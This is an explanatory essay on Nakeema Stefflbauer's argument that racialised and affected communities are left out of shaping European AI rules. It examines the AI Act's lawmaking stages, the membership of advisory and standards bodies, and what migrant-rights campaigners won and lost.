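# Nakeema Stefflbauer on who is excluded from shaping European AI policy

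## Who Stefflbauer is and how Europe makes its AI rules

Nakeema Stefflbauer is an American technology executive based in Berlin, where she founded FrauenLoop, a non-profit organisation that teaches programming to immigrant, refugee and resident women. She also writes and speaks about artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that the people most exposed to surveillance and automated decisions have little part in building the technology or limiting its use. Her argument raises the question of who takes part when European officials, politicians and their advisers make rules for AI.

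Who shapes the rules matters to people who will never take part in writing them. When a woman applies for a job in Germany, for example, a program may reject her CV before any recruiter reads it. She did not choose the program and may not know that it exists. The law determines whether the employer may use it, what its maker has to check beforehand and where she can complain. FrauenLoop has warned that a foreign school or a maternity leave on a CV can trigger such a rejection, according to the World Economic Forum's *This German non-profit is helping women break into the tech industry* (2021). If nobody who shaped the rules had those triggers in mind, the required checks could easily miss them.

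Stefflbauer's writing on this subject is only partly about lawmaking, and often about the United States. In *AI, Surveillance, and Suspicion*, Stefflbauer (2024) asked for more people who have experienced oppression "at the table in tech companies", and wanted lawmakers to do more than meet the founders of AI companies. The work is mainly about American surveillance, with a few European cases. Asking the same of the EU's procedures extends her argument, though she has taken part in at least one of those procedures.

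*Racialised communities* are groups that others treat as a separate race and disadvantage for it, such as Black people, Roma and many migrant communities in Europe. *Affected communities* are the people on whom someone uses an AI system, or who bear its errors, as distinct from those who build, buy or regulate it. The two overlap a lot, but a white German mother whom a CV filter rejects over parental leave belongs only to an affected community, and a Black software executive may work alongside the people who build AI, as Stefflbauer has. In *Algorithms Aren't Neutral*, a January 2026 article for the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, Karagianni argues for listening to affected communities in particular. She wants EU digital law to go beyond technical compliance and take seriously what people have lived through.

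### Her career and her two organisations

Stefflbauer studied history before working in software. She holds a doctorate from Harvard in modern Middle East history, according to *Gender, race, and the German tech divide*, the business school ESMT Berlin's page for its podcast interview with her. Her dissertation was on black-market trade, and she lived in Damascus while researching it. Humanity in Action's *Nakeema Stefflbauer* (2020) also lists a degree from Brown University and an executive MBA.

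Since then she has worked inside the industry she criticises, leading digitalisation projects, in which a company or public body moves its work onto new software. The Gunda Werner Institute's *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer* lists projects in the United States and Germany, in online learning, online retail, finance, insurance and business administration. The institute is the feminist arm of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party. An undated speaker's biography, re:publica's *Nakeema Stefflbauer*, credits her with more than 15 years of this work and lists her as a division director at ERGO Technology & Services, part of an insurance group, and as an angel investor for the venture capital firm Atomico.

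She founded FrauenLoop in 2016, after about two years in Berlin's technology sector. In *Dr. Nakeema Stefflbauer, founder and CEO of FrauenLoop*, an interview with the Berlin business programme Projekt Zukunft, she recalled leaving her neighbourhood every day for a "bubble" that was mostly male, mostly white and mostly under 35. She told Kpakima (2023), in *Meet The Woman Making German Tech More Inclusive*, that she had also met people who ran a training programme and did not care about its gender imbalance "so long as they had refugees to stand in the front of their photos". She went round refugee hostels looking for women who wanted to learn.

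FrauenLoop also accepts women who aren't refugees. Its mission statement, in GoVolunteer's *FrauenLoop*, lists women with "resident, immigrant, refugee, non-science, or family-status backgrounds" who might otherwise struggle to start or resume a technical career. FrauenLoop first taught web development. Stefflbauer then added data analysis, software testing, machine learning (programs that find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules) and an introduction to neural networks, according to her 2019 essay for the Gunda Werner Institute, *How Artificial Intelligence Hype Keeps Us Stuck in “The Good Old Days”*. Classes are in English and run in the evening. Refugees and asylum seekers get a subsidy, and FrauenLoop asks other students for a donation. Stefflbauer said in Salaam Gateway's *FrauenLoop helps immigrant and refugee women get tech jobs in Germany* that a woman with no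 technical background needs three cycles of classes and three or four weekend workshops, which take about a year, to reach a junior job.

FrauenLoop is small but has grown. In its first year it taught 10 to 15 women per cycle, half of them Syrian and half German. *In Germany, Tech Leaders Teach Refugees How To Code* (Kakissis, 2017) reported 15 students for each 12-week course. By 2019 a cycle averaged 30 to 35 women across three subjects, with about four immigrants or refugees for every German national, and over a hundred women had studied there. Kpakima's 2023 article reports that about 50 students complete the 12-month programme and that students have come from nearly 40 countries since the start.

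It is less clear how many of them find work. *Innovative Best Practices*, a profile from the EU-funded cooperation programme Interreg Central Europe, reports that eight of thirty graduates received offers of full-time technology jobs in 2019, after six in 2018. Stefflbauer told the World Economic Forum in 2021 that about 40% of graduates had found employment. Kpakima gives 10 to 15 full-time offers a year among those 50, or 20% to 30%. These figures need not conflict, since the 40% covers all graduates up to that date and may include part-time work. None of the figures has a comparison group, so they don't show how many of these women would have found such jobs anyway. Gelavizh Ahmadi, a physicist with Iranian and German citizenship, took the training in 2018 after a series of rejections and later became an AI developer for the car industry.

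Stefflbauer's other organisation, Techincolor.eu (also written Tech In Color), is a network of racially diverse technology leaders in Europe. According to ESMT Berlin, it aims to give senior professionals from diverse ethnic and racial backgrounds more visibility and opportunities. There are few such leaders. In a 2019 Atomico survey of 1,200 European technology founders, cited by the World Economic Forum, 84% identified as white and less than 1% as Black, African or Caribbean. Both organisations' published aims concern who works in technology companies, but a good job in software does not give someone access to lawmaking, which has separate routes of entry.

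### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sorts uses of AI by risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly for it in unrelated matters. High-risk uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), are legal under certain conditions. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Some other uses carry only a duty to be open with people, who should know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other software, such as a spam filter, faces almost no new obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models,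 the large systems that developers can adapt to many uses.

Most of these duties fall on "providers" and "deployers", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as developers and users. Here the deployer is the employer who runs the CV filter. The applicant is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Act lets her complain to a national authority and, after some high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation, but her protection depends mainly on the duties of the provider and the employer. Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties originally due in August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

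### How an EU rule on AI comes about

An EU law begins with the European Commission, the Union's executive, because in nearly all fields only the Commission may propose one. Before drafting a law, it often appoints an expert group of outsiders to advise it. In 2018 it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations before there was a bill. The Commission drew on the guidelines when it set out its plans. Joining such a group is valuable because advisers can still influence what counts as a problem at this early stage, but access is limited because outsiders must apply and the Commission chooses among them.

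Public consultation is the most open way to influence the rules. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options, and invited anyone to comment. *Roundtable dialogues for the future of AI in Europe*, from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes how the Commission also invited key figures from civil society, industry and research to contribute, and how the institute and the Commission's representation jointly held discussions. Trade associations pay staff to respond to consultations, but an individual has to hear about the consultation, find the time and turn a bad experience with a welfare office or a recruiter into comments on regulatory options.

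The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, and debate from then on was about that text. Anyone who wanted a practice banned had to find politicians willing to amend a specific article, which required legal drafting.

In the European Parliament, committees examine a proposal and members table amendments. Outsiders can take part by persuading a member, supplying wording, or speaking at a hearing. The Parliament's special committee on AI held a hearing on AI bias on 30 November 2021, with two panels of experts from academia, civil society and industry, followed by questions from members, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *European Parliament hearing on AI bias*. That committee could make recommendations but could not amend the bill.

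Political groups in the Parliament also hold hearings, and Stefflbauer spoke at one in Brussels on 12 December 2019, two months before the White Paper. Greens/EFA's *Automated Discrimination* (2019), the event's programme, lists her on the first panel, on how bias enters algorithmic systems, with two academics, a human rights specialist from New York University and a journalist. A member of the High-Level Expert Group spoke on the second panel. Gabriele Mazzini, a policy officer in the Commission's AI unit, responded to both, so Stefflbauer put her case to an official working on the subject at an early stage. She was there because six members of one political group chose to hold the event. Such hearings have no formal place in lawmaking, and nobody present had to act on what she said.

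The member states' governments also negotiate the text, through the Council. Their officials work largely behind closed doors, and an outsider's best route to them is usually the ministry in their own country. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, small teams from both meet with the Commission to settle a common text. Outsiders cannot attend these talks, so they rely on contacts and leaked drafts. The negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Both institutions adopted it the next spring, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

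The AI Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative but does not say how a company should measure that. Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps with detailed specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. European standards bodies write them through committees of experts sent by national standards bodies. Members attend for years, many of them on an employer's time. A decision about which groups a developer must test for errors can end up in a document that few people outside the committee will read. One reason for postponing the high-risk duties was to let companies have the standards first.

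Two new bodies advise on enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts and concentrates on general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum advises on standards and on problems in applying the Act, and the Commission selected its members from applicants in civil society, academia and industry. The forum is meant to balance different interests, and five institutions, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and its cybersecurity agency, have permanent seats, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Members of either body can issue warnings and recommendations, but the Commission and the national authorities make the decisions.

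The text can also change after it becomes law. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, went through the same lawmaking stages in eight months, against more than three years for the original Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces it from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to publication on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Besides the new dates, Orrick lists new bans and a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The change on bias is of direct interest to racialised communities, since a developer can hardly find out whether a system fails them more often without some data on who they are. An organisation that wanted a say on the amendment had to notice the proposal and respond within those eight months.

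### The German commissions

Germany takes part in EU lawmaking through its government's seat in the Council, and it has also set up its own advisory bodies. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, can establish a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) to examine a large question that does not yet call for a particular bill. In its study commission on AI, members of parliament and outside experts wrote recommendations for the whole parliament. The parties' parliamentary groups nominated the experts, so an outsider needed a party's backing to join. The federal government appointed the experts on the Data Ethics Commission and asked them for ethical guidelines and proposals on data, algorithms and AI. Neither commission could make law, but their advice could have an effect beyond Germany because the ministries that received it also help to settle the German position in Brussels.

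## Why she says missing people lead to harmful AI

Stefflbauer's argument starts with the people who design the software, before any commission or consultation. She has made parts of it in two essays, a few interviews and a series of talks, mostly to people who work in technology. She argues, roughly, that companies sell AI as neutral, but most of its designers have never lived under surveillance, so they miss what it can do to people who have. Lawmakers then meet the companies' founders, while the harm falls on people nobody consulted. Most of this argument is in her 2024 essay on surveillance, but most of the European material comes from elsewhere.

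### Selling AI as neutral

In 2019 Stefflbauer gave a half-hour talk, *A Modern Romance?*, at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. The abstract describes it only as a discussion of how AI "affects women and minorities in a free society". She used the romance theme again in an essay on AI hype, which the technology site HackerNoon published that July and the Gunda Werner Institute published in October. The essay compares AI with paranormal romance, fiction that offered readers an escape from real men with bad jokes and bad posture. According to HackerNoon's short summary, which may not be in her words, the industry hypes AI as "purely data-driven" and as far from human error as a vampire is from a dorky office-mate.

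The joke has a practical side, because an employer who thinks a program has no human failings has little reason to ask whose failings went into it. Stefflbauer explained how those failings get in when she spoke to Umberto Bacchi of the Thomson Reuters Foundation about hiring in Germany. His 2021 article, which the World Economic Forum republished, also ran as *Women get help to outsmart AI*. If a company's past technical hires never took maternity leave, a program that learns from those hires can treat leave as what she called "a disqualifying factor", even though nobody programmed it to. German CVs usually state the applicant's age, nationality and marital status, which gives such a program many personal details to use.

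She was early to object to the claim that AI is neutral, but she is not alone. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a critical study from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, Rehak (2026) counts neutrality and objectivity among the pervasive stories about AI since the release of ChatGPT, which came three years after Stefflbauer's essay. This part of her argument is weak, though, as an account of what European lawmakers believed. In *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence*, Lacroix (2020) blamed biased data, careless design and a lack of transparency and accountability. He reported to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Act makes providers check their data for bias, which would be pointless if its drafters had thought AI neutral. The sales pitch that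 AI is neutral probably matters more for employers and public offices deciding whether to buy it.

### What designers miss

Stefflbauer wrote on 7 February 2024 in Tech Policy Press, an American publication on technology and democracy, that designers with "little or no experience of being under surveillance or encountering state violence" are "incapable of recognizing the dangers in what they build". She was referring to software that supposedly recognises people by their walk or voice, or reads their emotions. She complained that some people in the industry see such tools as innovations that someone will build anyway, and so think they may as well be built here and now.

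Her evidence is mostly autobiographical. Growing up in Brooklyn, she felt she was followed in public because she was Black, and she says she moved abroad to escape that. In Damascus she saw how a police state watches people, though her American passport protected her from the secret police. Many of her students in Berlin escaped governments that spied on them and still try to avoid online tracking. A person with that history sees a delivery drone as a camera over the house. She expects someone will eventually use the pictures for another purpose, such as a criminal investigation. Stefflbauer thinks AI surveillance is worse than the old kind because you could at least see and question the man who followed you round a shop.

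In the 2021 interview, she applied the same reasoning to Germany and to ordinary office software. She said women and ethnic minorities need an active part in testing, creating and rolling out software, or they are "either going to be ignored" or harmed by it. This claim is milder than the one about surveillance, because she described what tends to happen to people who are absent and made no claim about what those present can understand.

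Stefflbauer's talk most focused on Europe was *Dodging AI Dystopia* (Stefflbauer, 2022), a keynote on 13 July 2022 at EuroPython, a conference for users of the Python programming language. Its subject was the many algorithms in EU education, employment and public safety systems. The abstract is addressed to engineers, designers, testers and product managers who want to slow the "Automation of Everything" but don't know how. It mentions courts of justice as one defence, and in the subtitle she warns the audience that they "can't save the world alone". So she was treating people who build software as possible allies.

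She has also appeared on at least three podcasts, whose published descriptions mostly cover her career and the position of women and migrants in technology. ESMT Berlin (2021) introduced her 2 March 2021 episode by describing her work for women and people of colour in an industry it saw as troubled by "sexism, racism, and xenophobia". The Weizenbaum Institute's *Purple Code with Nakeema Stefflbauer* calls her a "decolonial researcher". AIhub's *GRACE Podcast* (2022) announces a conversation with Harriett Jernigan, a Stanford lecturer, for a student-run journal on AI ethics, and lists Stefflbauer's degrees and business interests. None of these descriptions quotes her on European AI law.

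### Lawmakers, founders and the people nobody asked

Stefflbauer was bothered that lawmakers meeting with AI founders ignored who buys the products and how badly they may work. She meant lawmakers "in the US and elsewhere", but gave no example of a European meeting. Her own record includes a small exception, the 2019 hearing in the European Parliament. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who responded there, later led the drafting of the AI Act proposal.

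In the Greens/EFA programme, Stefflbauer's panel on the problems had 75 minutes for five speakers and Mazzini's response. The session after the break covered laws and remedies, with a policy manager from the digital rights organisation Access Now, a former programme director of Privacy International and a machine learning engineer who campaigned on privacy. Stefflbauer, who had worked with refugees, shared her panel with academics and a human rights specialist, so the line-up doesn't support the idea that she was there to supply the grievances while professional campaigners supplied the law. The programme doesn't include the speakers' answers, so it can't show what Mazzini took from her.

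Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Nakeema Damali Stefflbauer* later listed the panel among her keynotes, which makes it sound grander. Panellists did not need long experience in the field. Sanne Blauw, a Dutch journalist on the same panel, announced the event in The Correspondent's *I'm speaking at the European parliament about AI discrimination* and admitted that she had been writing about AI for only a couple of months.

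Stefflbauer told Projekt Zukunft that FrauenLoop's biggest success was probably being invited to a European parliamentary panel to be presented as a model for bringing adult women into programming. That may have been a different event, but if it was the same one, her hosts had asked her to present a training programme as well as a critique.

Stefflbauer deals most directly with the people AI affects in *Future Tense*, a piece she and the artist Nushin Yazdani presented in a Berlin theatre's online programme on 27 March 2020. Stefflbauer and Yazdani (2020) asked what it is like to live in "a world that was designed without you" and to dodge tools that "exclude, victimize, or mis-classify you". Yazdani works on digital justice, and the wording could be hers as much as Stefflbauer's. The piece was later shown in Detroit.

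Lena Rohrbach applies this point to European law in a 2024 article listed on the Gunda Werner Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. She argues that the AI Act protects refugees even less than other people because it exempts security authorities from some of its limits on high-risk technology. Stefflbauer's essays do not make this kind of claim about a specific legal text.

Stefflbauer thinks the harm will spread beyond the people who suffer it first. The 2024 essay ends with the prediction that everyone may soon have some idea of what it is like "to live in America while Black". On this view, a warning from Black people is useful to everyone else, whether or not they care about fairness.

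### Her examples

The same essay briefly mentions several cases from outside the United States, without giving names. Police in Argentina jailed a man for days after face recognition software linked him to crimes he had not committed. In New Zealand, detection software wrongly flagged students for using AI to cheat. Dutch social services agencies faced accusations of discrimination over what amounted to profiling.

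More than one Dutch agency fits the last description. In the best-known case, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the office had used applicants' nationality in a system that flagged applications as risky. It found the practice unlawful and discriminatory, so Stefflbauer's word "accused" is, if anything, too cautious here.

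A second Dutch program, SyRI, combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The District Court of The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The judges mentioned a risk of bias against people with an immigrant background but did not rule that SyRI had discriminated.

The Argentine example supports her argument less clearly. Her description matches the case of Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police arrested at a Buenos Aires railway station in 2019 and held for six days over a robbery in a distant city. An official had entered his identity number in the database of fugitives instead of that of the wanted man, who had the same first name and surname. The software seems to have matched his face correctly to a faulty record. More diverse camera engineers would not have prevented the clerical mistake,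 but someone who had been arrested by mistake might have insisted on a quick way to undo such arrests.

A 2023 study by Liang and colleagues at Stanford is relevant to the New Zealand case. They tested seven programs for detecting AI-written text, which wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers but made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Stefflbauer does not say whether the New Zealand students were native speakers. She also does not say who designed the system in any of these cases or what the designers had lived through, although her claim about designers depends on this. The examples show that automated systems hurt people who had no say in them, but not whether different designers would have done better.

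### Whether designers need to have lived it

If "incapable" is meant literally, one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim, and Amazon's experimental recruiting program looks like one. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's *Project "FINDHR"*, an account of a European project on discrimination in hiring, reports emerged during the program's testing phase that it was filtering out women's CVs. Amazon said it ended its recruiting project before using the software. People can compare how often a program rejects women and men even if they aren't among the women it rejected.

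Stefflbauer's own conduct doesn't fit the literal reading either. Her keynote to a hall full of engineers makes sense only if they can come to see the dangers. She also writes that she learned more about the threat of surveillance from working with her students, so she herself learned about a danger by listening. She may have meant only that designers are unlikely to spot such dangers unprompted. Strong wording is acceptable in an opinion essay, but a rule about who must take part should rest on this more careful claim.

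That version holds that affected people tend to notice harms earlier, including some that nobody else would think to look for. Feminist standpoint theory, which philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s on, offers a reason to believe this. Nancy Hartsock, adapting Marx's view of workers, argued in 1983 that women's position in the division of labour gives them a vantage point on society that men in power lack. Patricia Hill Collins wrote in 1986 about Black women who worked as servants in white households and saw their employers' family life up close but never belonged to it. To get by, they had to know both how the household was supposed to work and how it really did, while their employers needed to know much less about them. Likewise, a manager whose CV always passes the filter has no reason to wonder about it.

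According to Alison Wylie, who restated the theory in 2003, people in an oppressed group have to work out what they know by reflecting on their experience, often together, and don't get better knowledge automatically. The advantage also holds for only some questions. Having been followed round a shop may help someone foresee how the police will use a camera, but it gives her no special insight into how the camera's software works.

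Face recognition best supports the careful version of the argument. Joy Buolamwini, one of four Black women whom Stefflbauer names among AI's most vocal critics, was a graduate student when she found that face-tracking software did not detect her until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, another of the four, then tested three programs already on the market that guess a person's gender, using photographs of 1,270 African and European parliamentarians. *Gender Shades*, their 2018 paper, reported that the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini's experience made her suspect a problem, but it took a test to produce evidence that companies could not dismiss.

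But many systems judge people without giving them any sign of it. Stefflbauer herself says that a rejected applicant may go on "applying and applying and not understanding why", and that AI surveillance is often invisible. The World Economic Forum reports that Gelavizh Ahmadi, the physicist who trained at FrauenLoop, got more replies after she removed her Iranian nationality from her CV. But she could not tell whether a program or a person had been turning her down.

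Outsiders with data can do much better at this. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms and found that many of them produced false matches for Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white ones, a disparity no individual could have discovered from her own life.

Tests still depend on someone choosing what to test. Sex is an obvious category, partly because discrimination law names it. Having attended a foreign school is less obvious, and people who have lost jobs over it are more likely to think of it. Researchers can also ask them. The FINDHR project talked to people from underrepresented groups in seven European countries, including Germany, and AlgorithmWatch CH reports that many described feeling powerless and frustrated. The objection therefore shows that designers don't need to have lived through a harm to find it, but it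 is much weaker against the claim that someone has to consult people who have.

Consulting excluded people achieves little if nobody with power acts on what they say. In the Dutch benefits scandal, parents had been protesting for years before the data protection authority reported, and the national ombudsman had criticised how one group of them was treated in 2017. The parents had noticed the problem early, as standpoint theory would predict, but the benefits office did not believe them.

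## Who has taken part in European and German AI policymaking

Franciska Manuputty, a single mother, was among the Dutch parents whom the tax office wrongly accused. The office ordered her to repay €30,000, and she came to rely on food banks. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) starts from her case and argues that industry lobbyists, big technology companies and political elites shaped the AI Act, while immigrants, Roma and others whom such systems hit hardest were left out. This claim about Europe is bolder than any in Stefflbauer's essays, which don't discuss who sat on particular EU or German bodies. Alrawi doesn't count participants either, but most of these bodies have public membership lists, which support part of his claim.

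### The advisers before the AI Act

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group had 52 members. Going by the names and employers on the official list, 22 were women and at least 20 came from companies or trade associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. Fewer than ten came from civil society, even counting consumer groups and trade unions. The Commission did appoint someone from an affected community's own organisation, an Austrian association of blind and partially sighted people, but no one from an anti-racist or migrant organisation.

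Membership in the expert group did not guarantee influence. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper Tagesspiegel in April 2019 that it had only four ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the phrase disappeared from the guidelines after other members, many of them from industry, objected. One of his examples was the scoring of citizens by the state, and the AI Act later banned certain kinds of social scoring.

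Alrawi's claim that the consultations were "largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens and nonprofit civil society groups" is too strong for the 2020 White Paper. The Commission received 1,215 replies, of which 406 came from individual citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, and 160 from civil society, including 22 trade unions. The rest came mainly from universities and public authorities. Nearly nine in ten of those who answered the question on risks were concerned about discriminatory outcomes. However, the figure for citizens doesn't distinguish a law professor from a cleaner whom a program had turned down for a job, and the Commission published no breakdown by ethnicity.

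In Germany, the Bundestag's study commission on AI consisted of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. The experts included people from IBM, SAP, the chip maker Infineon and the digital industry association Bitkom, as well as a board member of the trade union ver.di. The Data Ethics Commission had 16 members, of whom seven were women and ten were academics. Its members also included the president of the industry federation BDI and the head of the national consumer federation. Neither commission had a member from an anti-racist or migrant organisation.

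Women held more than 40% of the seats on both the Data Ethics Commission and the European Commission's expert group, so neither body shut out women in general. Stefflbauer is mostly concerned about women such as the refugees and immigrants who come to FrauenLoop, and the gender totals don't show whether anyone like them was a member.

### The standards committee

Industry has its largest share in JTC 21, the committee that writes the technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run jointly. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members. Of these, 55% came from companies or consultancies, 16% from universities and 9%, or 13 people, from civil society. The EU previously relied on such standards for matters like machine safety and chemicals in toys, and the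 AI Act is the first law for which it uses them to put rules on fundamental rights into practice. Toy companies' engineers are an obvious source of advice on chemicals in toys, but it is less obvious that software companies' engineers should decide how much unequal treatment of job applicants is acceptable.

These numbers come from a critic and are hard for outsiders to check. In a question to the Commission, the campaigners complained that there was no list of participants and no minutes of meetings. The Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that binds every participant, but this does not identify the participants. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions and opened an inquiry (*How the European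 Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

A standard can still reflect the interests of a group that is absent from the committee drafting it. The European Trade Union Confederation, which follows the committee's work, reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the draft on risk management covers risks to fundamental rights and explicitly considers the needs of "vulnerable people". The effect will depend largely on what companies have to do about those needs, and there is still time to debate that. By October 2026, only one of the standards the Commission had requested, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers keep up to date.

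### The forum and the panel

The Advisory Forum is the one new body in which the AI Act gives civil society a formal role. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that has a seat in the forum, treats these 36 as the public-interest side. That count could be too high, since many trade associations are also registered as non-profits, or too low, since some of the academics may well side with the rights groups. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission meant the selection to reflect gender and geographical balance, but the Commission's summary of the result gives no figures for women or for organisations of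 racialised people.

The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but the members did not meet until 19 June 2026. In April, 35 organisations and researchers, including the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), had protested in a letter to the Commission's AI Office. EDRi warned in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that the delay risked excluding the communities most affected by AI. ECNL says that because of the delay, there was no structured advice while the Commission worked on its guidelines for high-risk systems and while the EU amended the Act.

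The Scientific Panel has 60 members, most of them academics. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the selection rules allowed at most three people of any one nationality and preferred the underrepresented gender among equally qualified candidates. Members who had advised before include Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, who sat on the High-Level Expert Group, and Judith Simon, who sat on the German Data Ethics Commission. The published list gives each member's nationality and includes one national of an African country, Egypt. Nationality reveals little about race, because a Black German would appear on the list as German. It also matters less whether this panel includes people who know what a CV filter can do to an applicant, since it works on general-purpose models. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss of control over AI and on self-improving AI.

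### Why nobody can simply count race

Political scientists call it *descriptive representation* when a body includes people who share a group's characteristics, whether or not they advance its interests. It is easy to measure roughly for gender, but for race there are usually no population figures to compare against, because most EU countries, including Germany, keep no official statistics on it. One reason in Germany is the memory of how the Nazi state registered Jews, Sinti and Roma. EU data protection law also treats ethnic origin as sensitive information, which organisations may process only under certain conditions.

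Instead of race, German statisticians record whether people or their parents immigrated or were born without German citizenship. Their figures therefore include the son of a Danish immigrant but not a Black woman whose parents were both born with German citizenship. The closest thing to a count of Black people in Germany is an estimate of more than a million, or about 1.2% of the population, from the Afrozensus, a 2020 survey by Black community organisations. Guessing members' race from names and photographs would be unreliable and unpleasant.

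Suppose someone could count the Black members of a 38-person body, the size of the Bundestag's study commission, and found none. This is an illustration, not a finding about that commission. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and a lottery picks *n* members, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1.2% and *n* at 38, this comes to about 63%. A fair lottery would produce a commission without a Black member more often than not, so the absence would prove very little. For a group that makes up a quarter of the population, as people with a migration background did in Germany at the time, the chance is about 1 in 56,000, so their absence would be striking. A lottery for a body as large as the Advisory Forum would leave out the 1.2% group only about 12% of the time.

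Commission members are not chosen at random. Half the study commission's members came from the Bundestag, where about 8% of the members elected in 2017 had a migration background, according to the information service Mediendienst Integration. A shortage of people with a migration background on the commission could therefore have arisen at the election, before the parliamentary groups chose anyone. The missing organisations are therefore better evidence than any guess about missing people, because the lists name organisations. None of the three advisory bodies that worked before the AI Act included an organisation that represented migrants or opposed racism.

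### What the campaigners won and lost

Those organisations did take part from outside. In December 2022 they and many others published *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, a European Digital Rights (EDRi) statement on migration that demanded specific amendments. EDRi drafted it with Access Now, the Refugee Law Lab and PICUM, a network that works for undocumented migrants, and ENAR supported it. The list of signatories has 165 numbered entries, two of which are duplicates, and 30 individuals also signed. Many signatories were large human rights organisations, but the Movement of Asylum Seekers in Ireland, the Ivorian Community of Greece, a Spanish Roma association and International Women* Space Berlin also signed. Neither of Stefflbauer's organisations is on the list.

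So groups were not excluded from the lobbying stage, at least if they had a network to join. It is harder to say how much the smaller groups shaped the text they signed, because specialists in digital and migration law drafted it. By then, EDRi itself was part of an effort to decolonise the digital rights field, which the effort's initiators thought had left racialised people out.

The campaigners wanted the Act to ban four uses of AI in migration control: forecasts that authorities use to stop people from moving, automated risk profiles of individual migrants, emotion recognition, and face recognition at borders. They also wanted more systems on the high-risk list and an end to the exemption for the EU's own migration databases.

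Parliament's text of June 2023 gave them some of this. It banned emotion recognition at borders, in policing, at work and in schools, and put migration forecasting on the high-risk list. The final Act, which Parliament had to agree with the governments, bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. It leaves forecasting off the high-risk list and allows risk profiles of migrants as a high-risk use. Police and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has exceptions and does not cover border control points.

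They made some gains. The Act treats systems that detect or identify people at borders as high-risk, which the Commission's proposal had not done under its migration heading. The old migration databases no longer have an open-ended exemption, but their operators have until the end of 2030 to comply. In policing, the Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but officers can still use such predictions in combination with other facts about the person.

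The order of events suggests that campaigners influenced Parliament and then lost much of that influence in the talks with governments, where outsiders had the least access. But many members of Parliament may already have agreed with the campaigners. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed transcripts of two hearings of Parliament's special committee on AI and found that the members all acknowledged bias and discrimination, although some also believed that AI was sentient. Governments wanted freedom for their police and border guards, and a few more seats on an expert group in 2018 probably would not have changed their minds.

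### Whether anyone has to ask the people affected

The 2022 statement called for anyone using a high-risk system to first assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the result. Parliament's 2023 text kept the assessment and added a duty to consult. Deployers had to notify relevant stakeholders and, "to the best extent possible", involve representatives of the people the system was likely to affect, such as equality bodies and consumer protection agencies. They also had to allow six weeks for replies. Consultation was optional for small and medium-sized companies.

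The final Article 27 kept the assessment but left out the duty to consult. A deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. Nothing in the article's current text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to speak to anyone in those groups.

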